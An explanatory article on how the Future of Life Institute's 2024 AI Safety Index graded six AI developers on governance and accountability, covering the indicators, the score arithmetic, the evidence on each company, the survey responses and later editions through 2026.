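# The FLI AI Safety Index 2024: how six AI developers were graded on governance and accountability

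## What the index is and how the governance grades were made

The AI Safety Index is a report card on companies that develop general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, published the first edition on 11 December 2024. Seven outside experts graded six companies in six areas, which FLI calls domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety strategy, governance and accountability, and transparency and communication. FLI has published three more editions since, most recently in July 2026, when seven reviewers again gave the grades, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

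The governance and accountability domain concerns the companies themselves more than their models. Reviewers judged whether a firm's legal form, board, executives and past conduct would lead it to put public safety before profit when the two conflict. No company received a grade above C+. The grades and scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*.

| Company | Governance grade | Governance score |
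|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.42 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | 1.68 |
| OpenAI | D+ | 1.43 |
| Zhipu AI | D | 1.18 |
| Meta | D- | 0.80 |
| xAI | F | 0.57 |

The scores use the US grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F.

### FLI, the companies and the panel

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, gives grants, runs public campaigns and presses governments to regulate AI. It argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that AI companies should meet safety standards just as airlines and drug makers do, and in *Our mission* it calls the present development of frontier AI (the most capable models) unsafe and unaccountable. FLI had taken a public position on the industry well before it graded these companies. Its best-known earlier act was a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training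 large models and drew 30,000 signatories, by TIME's count.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gets most of its money from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a large unconditional gift in 2021, according to its *Finances*. Part of that gift serves as an endowment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, one of the six graded companies, funded FLI's first research grants soon after its founding. FLI now refuses donations from AI companies, including Musk's. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities.

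Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a professor at MIT, said at the launch that the index was meant to show ordinary people "where these AI labs stand on safety issues" (Hardin, 2024, *AI Safety Index Released*). FLI also hoped to influence the companies by giving public credit for good practice and helping people tell "genuine safety measures from empty claims" (Future of Life Institute, 2024, *AI Safety Index*).

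FLI picked the companies it expected to be able to build the most powerful models by 2025. Five are American or American-owned: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). FLI added the Chinese firm Zhipu AI (GLM) to extend the index beyond the United States.

Tegmark invited the seven reviewers, who volunteered their time:

- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, Turing Award winner and founder of the research institute Mila
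- Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University
- David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal
- Tegan Maharaj, who works on responsible AI at HEC Montréal
- Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley
- Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode Justice
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook

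FLI chose panelists from universities and nonprofits rather than industry to limit conflicts of interest. The resulting group was rather close-knit, with three of the seven (Bengio, Krueger and Maharaj) at Mila and two more at Berkeley. Newman studies how to hold AI developers accountable, which is close to the subject of the governance domain. But none of the biographies that FLI printed mentions company law, which is central to a good part of that domain.

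### The ten governance indicators

An indicator is a single item of evidence within a domain. FLI chose 42 of them, and governance got ten, more than any other domain. FLI had two tests for including an indicator. It had to bear on conduct that academics and policymakers widely recognise as relevant to safety, and the available evidence had to show meaningful differences between the companies. These were the ten:

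1. Company structure. Would the firm's legal form let it put safety first in a critical situation, or could shareholders push it to release a capable but dangerous system? An ordinary company and a public benefit corporation differ here. The latter is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests.
2. Board of directors. How independent are the directors, do they have any unusual powers over safety (the power to reverse a release, say), and do they have a mandate to rank safety above profit?
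3. Leadership. What do the top executives stand to gain financially, and do they have such a mandate?
4. Partnerships. Does the firm have deals big enough to shape its strategy, such as those with the cloud providers that supply its computing power?
5. Internal review. Which bodies inside the firm check decisions to build or release highly capable models? Ethics boards, risk committees of the board and audit teams all count.
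6. Mission statement. Does the stated mission explicitly put safety first?
7. Whistleblower protection and non-disparagement agreements. Can staff report dangers without reprisal, and does the firm make departing employees sign contracts that bar them from criticising it?
8. Compliance with public commitments. Which voluntary pledges has the firm signed, and is there evidence that it broke any?
9. Military, warfare and intelligence applications. What dealings does the firm have with armed forces and intelligence agencies?
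10. Terms of service. Does the firm give its users any assurance about the quality, reliability or accuracy of its products?

Most of these indicators have an obvious good and bad result, but military work does not. FLI asked for "any information" about it and never told reviewers whether a defence contract should lower a grade. A reviewer who thinks armed forces should stay away from AI and one who thinks democracies need it could interpret the same entry in opposite ways. The terms of service barely meet FLI's own requirement that indicators show differences between companies, because all six offer their services "as is" and disclaim any warranty of quality.

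The list of governance indicators also overlaps with the domain for safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules for testing their models and adding safeguards as dangerous abilities appear. FLI also recorded the powers these frameworks give to boards and internal committees under the governance indicators, so a company with a detailed framework could earn credit for it twice. FLI later reduced the number of governance indicators, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), its December 2025 edition, has four.

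### Evidence and grading sheets

FLI gathered its evidence between 14 May and 27 November 2024. Most of it was public: policy documents, research papers, company websites and news reports. To fill the gaps, FLI sent the companies a survey of 85 questions in seven categories. Fourteen questions were on governance. One was a box for comments, and the other 13 were more detailed than the indicators. For example, FLI asked whether directors held a financial stake in the company, whether the board trained for crises, and whether an internal audit team reported directly to the board. It also asked whether current and former employees could raise concerns with regulators through a verifiably anonymous channel, and whether the company had a chief risk officer with no responsibility for revenue. Another question was whether the company had a plan for sharing extreme windfall profits with all of humanity,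 which none of the ten indicators covers.

Only two of the six companies gave substantive answers to the survey questions. FLI put the relevant answers into the grading sheets, the tables of evidence it gave to reviewers, which had a row for each indicator and a column for each company. It labelled every fact that came from the survey, so reviewers could see when an entry relied on a company's own account. Other entries linked to their sources. FLI printed the sheets as an appendix to the report, which is the most useful part of the exercise for anyone who wants to check it, because they can read the same evidence the reviewers were given.

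With the evidence came a rubric for each domain, which FLI itself called rough. For governance the letters had these meanings:

| Letter | Meaning in the governance domain |
|---|---|
| A | Exemplary governance on every indicator; the firm is well set up to put public safety and widely shared benefits before profit, and follows best practice from other safety-critical industries |
| B | Very strong practices and structures, which fully ensure that the firm prioritises public safety |
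| C | Considerable efforts, which guide the firm towards prioritising public safety |
| D | Minimal efforts towards responsible governance |
| F | No governance mechanisms that protect public safety |

The standard for a B is much higher than the standard for a C. A B requires structures that "fully ensure" the priority of safety, and a company can do a great deal without meeting that standard. Anthropic's C+ therefore means a little better than considerable effort, while the D+ that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each received means a little better than minimal effort.

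### How the reviewers graded

Each reviewer read the sheet for a domain and gave every company a letter grade, with a short justification and suggestions for improvement. FLI told them to grade on an absolute scale rather than rank the companies against one another, though it also coloured some cells in the sheets to mark the best and worst performers on an indicator, which encourages comparison. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit and draw on knowledge from outside the sheet. Because no formula converts the ten indicators into a governance grade, we can't tell how much an independent board raised a grade or a harsh non-disparagement agreement lowered it.

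At least four reviewers graded each domain, and FLI averaged their grades. It published the averages and a summary of the comments but not the individual grades, so readers can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed. xAI, for example, received an F with an average of 0.57. Since an F counts as zero, at least one reviewer must have given xAI a higher grade.

The governance scores suggest that only six of the seven panel members graded this domain. Every letter on the scale has a value with one decimal place, which limits the averages that a given number of reviewers can produce. Seven reviewers can't produce Anthropic's 2.42, because the nearest possible averages are 2.41 and 2.43. Five can't produce OpenAI's 1.43. Four could produce all six governance scores only if FLI had rounded some halves up and others down. Six could produce every score. This inference assumes that everyone who graded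 the domain graded all six companies with ordinary letters.

### From averages to letters

FLI doesn't say how it converted averages back into letters, but all 36 domain grades and all six overall grades are consistent with rounding down to the nearest letter. For example, Google DeepMind's governance score of 1.68 became a D+, which starts at 1.3, although it was only 0.02 below the 1.7 needed for a C-.

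Rounding to the closest letter instead would have changed half the governance grades. DeepMind would have had a C-, Zhipu AI a D+ (its 1.18 is closer to 1.3 than to 1.0) and xAI a D-. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would have kept theirs. DeepMind's grade is the most sensitive to small changes. If there were six reviewers, one of them raising their grade by one step, from a D+ to a C- for example, would have added between 0.05 and 0.07 to the average, enough to give the company a C-. The scores are a better guide than the letters here because DeepMind and OpenAI both have a D+ even though their scores differ by a quarter of a point.

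The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. Anthropic's scores add up to 2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63 = 12.79, and dividing by 6 gives the printed figure of 2.13. Governance therefore counts for one sixth of the total, even though it holds almost a quarter of the indicators.

| Company | Overall score as printed | Average of six domains | Average without governance |
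|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| Zhipu AI | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The sum matches the printed score exactly for four companies. For Zhipu AI and Meta it is slightly higher, by more than rounding can explain, but not by enough to change either company's letter grade or rank. Leaving governance out doesn't change the overall ranking. At the bottom of the governance ranking, Meta is ahead of xAI, but xAI is ahead overall because it scored much higher for transparency.

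### The survey penalty and the bonus that FLI dropped

FLI made two adjustments to its plan that could be mistaken for part of the governance grade. One was a penalty for companies that did not engage with the survey. FLI subtracted it from the transparency and communication score and told reviewers to ignore survey participation when they graded that domain. The size of the penalty is unclear, because it is "one grade step" (roughly a third of a point) in the method chapter but "one grade point" in the grading sheet. Divided by six in the overall score, it lowered that score by about 0.06 or 0.17. It did not change the governance score, though a company that did not respond could still lose out there indirectly, because it missed the chance to give reviewers unpublished information.

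The other was a bonus for the two smaller companies, xAI and Zhipu AI. FLI reasoned that stronger models probably carry more risk, so the leading firms should meet a higher standard. It told reviewers in the grading instructions that it would add a third of a grade step to the smaller firms' results after averaging. It then dropped the bonus for simplicity and says this did not change the ranking.

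Whether that is right depends on the size of the bonus, which FLI again describes in two ways. A third of a grade step is about 0.1, which would have left the order unchanged. But the method chapter describes the bonus as "1/3 extra point", and a third of a point would have lifted Zhipu AI's overall score from 1.11 to 1.44, past OpenAI's 1.32. Applied to governance alone, it would have put Zhipu AI (1.51) above OpenAI (1.43), and xAI (0.90) above Meta (0.80). The reviewers had also graded in the belief that FLI would adjust for company size afterwards. Any who therefore made no allowance for size themselves left xAI and Zhipu AI with slightly lower grades than they intended.

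## The evidence and the reviewers' reasons, company by company

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained each company's governance grade in one or two sentences that condense several reviewers' comments. The evidence given to the reviewers fills five pages of FLI's report. Much of it does not appear in the published reasons, and some of those reasons have little to do with governance. The facts below are those FLI recorded up to November 2024.

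### Anthropic

Anthropic was a Delaware public benefit corporation whose charter purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Unusually, it also had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees (five, by FLI's count) had no financial interest in the company. The trustees could choose and remove a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, so investors who want a faster release can in principle replace a board that refuses. They would find it harder to replace a board that trustees had mostly chosen.

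Most of this protection was not yet in place. The board had four members, and FLI counted only one of them as independent. Its specific powers over safety came from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The board had to approve any change to the policy, in consultation with the trust, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead. FLI recorded no formal power for either body to veto a release.

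Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also had to make sure the company followed the policy. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer went to the board. A separate team tried to find weaknesses in the company's safety evaluations.

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2 billion. Anthropic had also agreed to train its next leading model mainly on Amazon's infrastructure, including its chips. Anthropic maintained that these deals did not make its governance less independent. FLI cited no case of either investor influencing a decision about safety, but a firm that supplies both money and computing power can have influence without a board seat. Anthropic had also admitted using non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. It had started to remove them, and said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say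 so and to raise safety concerns.

The panel's summary mentions none of these weaknesses. The reviewers credited Anthropic's founders with "considerable care" in building a structure that makes the company more likely to put safety first, and praised the Responsible Scaling Policy. The rubric's standard for a C is "considerable efforts", so the C+ fits their reasons well. The weaknesses may explain why Anthropic stayed well short of a B, but that is a guess.

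Much of this evidence came from Anthropic itself. Nearly every link on structure, the board, internal review and whistleblowing in the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet leads to the company's own website. FLI also told reviewers that the structure was "fine-tuned for ability to handle extreme events with humanity's interests in mind", which is closer to an endorsement than to evidence.

### OpenAI

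OpenAI's board looked stronger on paper. A nonprofit founded to benefit society controlled a for-profit subsidiary that was legally required to pursue the nonprofit's mission. The subsidiary capped returns to investors and employees, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Outsiders could not tell how high the cap was. Most of the directors were independent. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the board received monthly reports on dangerous capabilities and could reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model.

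The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That decision could have cost Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, a great deal of money. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and had a 49% profit-share agreement, but its licence did not cover AGI.

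OpenAI had more internal review than any other company in the index. A Safety Advisory Group assessed evidence of catastrophic risk, a board committee oversaw launches, and a joint board with Microsoft had to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. Microsoft admitted, however, that it had run a trial deployment of GPT-4 without waiting for the joint board's approval.

OpenAI's record was much worse than its structure. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it. Within days Altman was back and board members were leaving. An independent investigation later found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A former director accused him of withholding information for years and in some cases lying to the board.

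OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms that never expired and that they could not mention. Employees risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. After Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the terms, but journalists pointed to leaked paperwork with his signature. Former employees complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI was stopping staff from warning regulators about AI risks.

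In 2023 OpenAI promised a set amount of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, formed to work out how to control future systems that existing techniques could not. Both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in 2024. Leike complained that management had denied the team computing resources, and OpenAI promptly disbanded it. A group working on the company's readiness for AGI also broke up after its head, Miles Brundage, left. The board was considering whether to turn OpenAI into a for-profit public benefit corporation and give Altman equity.

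### Why OpenAI scored a point less than Anthropic

Anthropic scored 2.42 and OpenAI 1.43. OpenAI had more independent directors and its board could stop a release, so formal powers can't explain the gap. The panel commended OpenAI's "initial" nonprofit structure but cited the disbanded safety teams and the shift to a for-profit model as signs that the company was putting less emphasis on safety.

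The disbanded teams are a good reason to lower OpenAI's grade, because the company had made a specific public promise about safety and, by Leike's account, did not provide the resources to keep it. Altman's return is another good reason. Dismissing the chief executive is a board's strongest power, and OpenAI's directors could not make the dismissal last, so a reviewer could reasonably doubt that the next board would dare to reverse a release. The panel's summary mentions neither Altman's return nor the exit agreements, so we don't know how much either affected the grades.

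The for-profit shift is a weaker reason for giving OpenAI a lower grade. According to FLI's evidence, the board was only considering it, and Anthropic already had the proposed legal form, a public benefit corporation, so the form alone can't justify the lower grade. A better argument is that OpenAI was thinking of loosening an existing control, whereas Anthropic's trustees were due to gain power over time. Reviewers who reasoned this way were grading where the companies were heading, which the rubric neither requires nor rules out.

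A D in the rubric means "minimal efforts", and OpenAI's nonprofit control, capped returns and several review bodies are more than that. Its D+ makes sense only if the reviewers took marks off for the company's conduct. Much of the evidence on OpenAI came from journalists, former employees and leaked documents, while most of the evidence on Anthropic's governance came from Anthropic. Part of the gap between their grades may reflect how closely outsiders had looked at each company.

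### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's stated mission was to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and the company had two internal safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of leaders, made recommendations about developing and releasing models. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from future systems. FLI did not record that either council could block a release, and it found no information about whistleblower protections.

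Google owned DeepMind, and FLI described DeepMind's relationship with Google's leadership as "not transparent". DeepMind had tried and failed to win more independence in 2021. Most directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, were independent, but the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 51.3% of the votes, according to a 2017 news story that FLI cited.

The panel's reasons follow this evidence fairly closely. It saw "meaningful steps" in DeepMind's mission and its commitment to safety frameworks, but saw Alphabet's pursuit of profit as a constraint. "Meaningful steps" sounds more generous than "minimal efforts", which suits a company that only just missed a C-. The credit for safety frameworks is harder to understand, because all six companies had promised to write one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the panel scored DeepMind's at just 0.80 in the safety frameworks domain, below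 OpenAI's.

### Meta

Meta's corporate structure was much like Google's. It was an ordinary for-profit company with a mostly independent board, but Mark Zuckerberg, a founder and the chief executive, controlled 61.1% of the votes. Proposals to change the voting structure had failed every year since 2014. Independent directors offer limited protection against a chief executive who can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

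FLI found no information about any internal review of Meta's model releases. Meta's well-known Oversight Board seemed to deal only with policies for its social media platforms. Meta's mission, to help people build community and "bring the world closer together", did not mention safety. The US National Labor Relations Board had ruled that Meta's severance terms, under which it paid former employees not to criticise the company, unlawfully restricted workers' right to organise. Meta disagreed with the ruling.

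Meta scored 0.80, little more than half a point below OpenAI and less than half of DeepMind's 1.68. Since Meta and Google had similar voting structures, DeepMind's safety councils and mission probably explain much of the gap in their scores. The panel said that Meta's governance structure was not aligned with safety. Its other reasons concerned Meta's models. It gave some credit for red-teaming (attacking its own models to find flaws) and for CyberSecEval, a set of tests for cybersecurity risks, but objected that Meta had enabled misuse by releasing advanced models that anyone could download and modify.

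### xAI and Zhipu AI

xAI had registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". FLI told reviewers that this gave Musk a mandate to prioritise safety, and it said almost the same about Amodei at Anthropic. But xAI's purpose mentions neither AI nor safety. Musk was also the founder, chief executive and only director, so no other board member could hold him to any purpose at all. The main internal check was a safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who attended various meetings.

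The panel wrote that xAI had been much less active in governance than its competitors, had no internal board to review critical releases, and had published no substantial risk assessment. Under the rubric, an F means that a company has no governance mechanisms that protect public safety. That fairly describes xAI, whose chief executive supervises himself, even if its legal form was better than Meta's.

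Zhipu AI was a for-profit company with no independent directors, and its chief executive held a financial stake. Its risk committee consisted of a director, the chief executive and a vice-president, so the people who ran the company also reviewed its risks. However, the company reported that its board trained for crises and that an outside firm provided whistleblower protection services.

In explaining Zhipu AI's D, the panel noted that the company complied with China's AI safety regulations and shared risk data with the authorities, but found its governance "limited in scope and transparency". Neither positive point was in the governance sheet, though the data sharing was in the transparency sheet. Compliance with Chinese rules reflects Chinese law at least as much as the company's own efforts, so it is an odd reason to place Zhipu AI above Meta and xAI. Sharing risk data is a better reason,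 because it gives someone outside the company a chance to object.

### Military work

FLI gathered a lot of evidence on military and intelligence work, but the panel's summary does not mention it for any company.

- **OpenAI** removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024. It was working on cybersecurity tools with the US Department of Defense, and Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 for the department.
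- **Anthropic** had a partnership with the data company Palantir to give US defence and intelligence agencies access to Claude.
- **Google DeepMind** had secured a promise, when Google bought it in 2014, that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google nevertheless sold AI services to armed forces, and in May 2024 about 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter that called for an end to the contracts.
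- **Meta** had opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin. Chinese researchers had also built military applications on Llama, in breach of Meta's terms.

FLI found no information on xAI or Zhipu AI. They may still have done such work, but readers could easily mistake a blank entry for a clean record when they compare it with OpenAI's long entry.

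### Counting the same fact twice

For every company, at least one of the panel's governance reasons also came up in another domain.

| Company | Reason given under governance | Other domain where it came up | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (credit) | Safety frameworks | 1.67 |
| Google DeepMind | Commitment to safety frameworks (credit) | Safety frameworks | 0.80 |
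| OpenAI | Disbanded safety teams (fault) | Existential safety strategy | 0.93 |
| Zhipu AI | Risk data shared with the authorities (credit) | Transparency and communication | 2.17 |
| Meta | CyberSecEval and red-teaming (credit) | Risk assessment | 1.50 |
| Meta | Open release of models (fault) | Current harms | 1.18 |
| xAI | No published risk assessments (fault) | Risk assessment | 0 |
| xAI | No published risk assessments (fault) | Transparency and communication | 2.23 |

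xAI's missing risk assessments therefore came up in three of the six domains. If a fact costs a company a third of a point in each of three domains, it lowers the overall score by about 0.17, three times as much as in one domain. Meta's open releases had mixed effects. The panel criticised them under governance and current harms, but in the domain for existential safety strategy it noted that openness might reduce the risk of concentrated power.

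One reply to this objection is that FLI let reviewers weigh the evidence by their own judgement, so nobody broke a rule by bringing in a fact from another domain. There is also a good argument that they should, since well-governed companies should produce risk assessments, and a company that publishes none has probably failed at management as well as at testing. Tegan Maharaj, one of the reviewers, told TIME that "some companies are not even doing the basics" and argued that Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta could simply adopt existing guidelines.

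That is a better defence of the reviewers than of the scorecard, because anyone who reads the six grades as separate measurements will overestimate how much independent evidence there is against xAI or in favour of Anthropic. FLI took care not to count survey participation twice, but gave reviewers no similar instruction about facts that belonged to two domains.

### The call for outside checks

The panel's main recommendation for all six companies was that third parties validate their risk assessments and their compliance with their own safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reviewers consistently said that companies could not resist the incentive to cut corners on safety for profit without independent oversight. None of the ten governance indicators directly measures whether a company allows this validation. The closest, internal review, covers bodies inside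 the company, and FLI put outside assurance in the domain for safety frameworks.

Anthropic already planned to commission an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. OpenAI promised in its framework to have its risk evaluations independently audited, at intervals that the company or its board would choose. DeepMind said only that it would explore how to involve third parties.

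Stuart Russell, another reviewer, told TIME that no current safety work provides "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". An outside auditor, however strict, could therefore confirm that a company had kept its promises but not that its models were safe.

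## How the companies responded

Before grading began, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited all six companies to fill in its survey. xAI and Zhipu AI did so. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta emailed links to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to share anything. FLI included the survey answers and the substance of the emails at the end of its report.

### Links instead of answers

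Anthropic sent 14 links. It labelled only one "governance", the page on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but FLI used at least two others as governance evidence: the Responsible Scaling Policy and a post about how that policy was working, which FLI cited on whistleblowing and exit agreements.

DeepMind arranged its links under the survey's headings. For governance, it linked to its safety framework, a Google report on responsible AI and a document written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. FLI took its description of DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council from the summit document.

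The five links in Meta's email were about red-teaming, cybersecurity and open-source models, not its board, Mark Zuckerberg's voting control or its exit agreements. The email included the red-teaming and CyberSecEval work that earned Meta some credit, though the reviewers could also have found that work in FLI's evidence on risk assessment.

A company that responds by sending links can choose which subject to address. It can also avoid answering "no" to FLI's questions, many of which called for a yes or a no.

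### What xAI and Zhipu AI disclosed

The two companies that filled in the survey gave these answers to the governance questions, apart from the box for comments:

| Question | Zhipu AI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Do directors hold a financial stake? | Yes, all of them | Yes, all of them |
| Does the board have powers besides appointing a chief executive? | "Not convenient to disclose" | No answer |
| How do directors stay informed? | "Not convenient to disclose" | Weekly meetings |
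| Does the board have a risk committee? | A director, the chief executive and a vice-president | No answer |
| Does the board train regularly for crises? | Yes | No |
| Do senior executives hold a financial stake? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there an independent chief risk officer? | No | No answer |
| Does an internal body review decisions to release models? | No | "Not E's style" |
| Is there an internal audit team for risk management? | No | An adviser goes to "various random meetings to see what's happening" |
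| Can leaders put safety before profit, and does anything protect them from shareholders? | "Not convenient to disclose" | No answer |
| Which whistleblower arrangements exist? | An outside firm provides protection services | No option ticked |
| Can staff raise concerns through a verifiably anonymous channel? | Yes | No |
| Is there a plan for sharing windfall profits with humanity? | No | No |

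Neither company answered the question about putting safety before profit, which is the question the whole governance domain is meant to settle. Nor did either say what its board could do besides appoint a chief executive. Zhipu AI did say who sat on its risk committee, but that matters less than what its board could do.

xAI's answers read like one man's notes. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, wrote about himself in the first person, and "E" is presumably Elon Musk. In the comment box he added that he would write up whistleblower protections soon. It is unusual for anyone to describe a company's risk oversight so frankly in a document meant for publication, and the description is damning. An adviser who wanders into meetings has no power to stop a release and may not even hear about the meeting that matters.

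Asked whether xAI had published an explanation of its governance, Hendrycks replied "It's a PBC" (a public benefit corporation). But according to the July 2026 edition of the index, xAI had given up that status in May 2024, the month FLI began gathering evidence. His answer was therefore out of date when FLI printed it, and probably when he wrote it.

### What candour gained them

Answering the survey did little for the governance grades of xAI, which got an F, and Zhipu AI, which got a D. It may have hurt xAI, which confirmed that it had no internal review board for critical releases, one of the panel's reasons for the F. Zhipu AI probably benefited more, because its crisis training and outside whistleblower service were among the few favourable facts listed for it, but the panel mentioned neither when it explained the grade.

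A company with unfavorable answers was safer not responding. xAI's admission that it had no anonymous channel gave reviewers a firm reason to mark it down, while they could only suspect the same of DeepMind, whose entry was blank. OpenAI refused to participate and still scored above both participants because so much about its governance was already public.

FLI's penalty for not engaging applied to the transparency and communication grade, so it did not affect governance grades. xAI and Zhipu AI ranked first and second in transparency and communication, both with a C. Participation was only part of the reason, as the panel also praised xAI for supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

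### Public reactions in December 2024

The companies said little about their grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not respond to TIME's request for comment, and TIME could not reach Zhipu AI. DeepMind did tell IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that the index captured only some of its safety work.

That was true, and it would have been true of every company. In DeepMind's case an outsider could not see several things that bear directly on governance:

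- whether either of its safety councils had ever delayed or stopped a release, and whether Google's executives could overrule them
- what DeepMind's leaders had agreed with Google about who decides on safety
- how staff could report a danger, and what protected them if they did

Some of this evidence might have helped DeepMind. A record of releases that a council had blocked would count for more than any mission statement, but a company can have good reasons to keep it private, such as commercial secrecy or the security of its models.

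But DeepMind could have filled some of these gaps. FLI had asked what powers DeepMind's internal review bodies had, how they appointed their members and to whom they reported, and the company replied with documents that were already public. The objection also doesn't answer the panel's main criticism, which rests on Alphabet's ownership of DeepMind, because no internal document would change that.

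One of the gaps remained in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute wrote that it was still unclear which body inside DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

### Who answered the later surveys

Participation has grown. Of the six companies graded in 2024, two answered the first survey, three the second and five the most recent.

OpenAI was the first to change course, answering the survey for the July 2025 edition. xAI and Zhipu AI also answered it, but Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and the newly added Chinese company DeepSeek did not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Anthropic, which had the best governance grade in the first edition, was less forthcoming with FLI that summer than xAI, which had the worst.

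Five of eight companies responded for the December 2025 edition (Fortune, 2025). FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called this a win for transparency and said that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". This can only mean that as many as five had never taken part in one edition before, because xAI, for one, was responding for the third time.

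In July 2026, five of the nine companies responded to FLI's survey: Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu AI, by then called Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered all three earlier surveys. SpaceX had bought xAI that February, but FLI did not say why xAI had not responded.

The survey OpenAI agreed to complete in 2026 was also much less demanding than the one it had refused in 2024. The 2026 version had 34 questions, most of them multiple choice. Sixteen were about whistleblowing, and there was no longer a section on governance as a whole.

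In 2024 OpenAI told FLI nothing about its notorious exit agreements. In later answers, it said that its agreements with staff contained no non-disparagement clauses except mutual ones, and that its confidentiality clauses did not stop people from going to regulators.

OpenAI also revealed two gaps in its whistleblowing policy. From a list of concerns the policy might explicitly cover, it ticked four but left out misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. From a list of people protected against retaliation, it left out former employees. The second omission is serious because former employees had complained to regulators about OpenAI.

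### Whether the index changed what companies do

Google's greater openness about whistleblowing is the change that FLI most likely brought about. In 2024, FLI found nothing about whistleblowing at DeepMind. By July 2026, it reported that Google had shared more details of its policy through FLI's survey. Google probably shared them for the December 2025 edition, since it had not answered the survey that summer and told FLI in 2026 that nothing had changed since the year before.

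Google made this disclosure in direct response to FLI's questions for the index. Companies had a reason to reply, because FLI now rated whistleblowing policies on 29 points, each from 0 to 10, and gave a zero wherever it had no information. Google averaged 5.6, about the same as Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4), which had both published their policies. Z.ai skipped the section and averaged zero, even though it had told FLI in 2024 about an outside whistleblower service and an anonymous channel.

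Google changed how much it told FLI. DeepMind still had no public whistleblowing policy in 2026, and Google got 2 out of 10 for making its policy accessible. There is no evidence that Google rewrote any rule because of the index, and it is unclear whether the rules it described were new.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommended that Anthropic publish a full whistleblowing policy and match OpenAI's transparency. By June 2026 Anthropic had a public policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, although its broader whistleblowing policy remained internal. The timing is consistent with the index having influenced Anthropic, but the company did not mention the index when it described its latest revision. It said it had added reporting channels and aligned the policy with the newest version of its safety framework.

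New laws and codes explain these changes at least as well. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and protects those who report catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests that companies publish their whistleblower policy on their website. In its survey response, Meta said it was writing new procedures for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. This wording is almost identical to SB 53's, so Meta was probably responding to that law.

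xAI's promise is a simpler test, since Hendrycks made it in the survey itself. A year later xAI told FLI that it had a whistleblowing policy, named the role responsible for it and described protections against retaliation. It had still not published the policy by mid-2026, and FLI gave what it knew of it an average of 1 out of 10. If "soon" meant a written policy that staff could use, xAI may have kept its word, but outsiders have no way to check.

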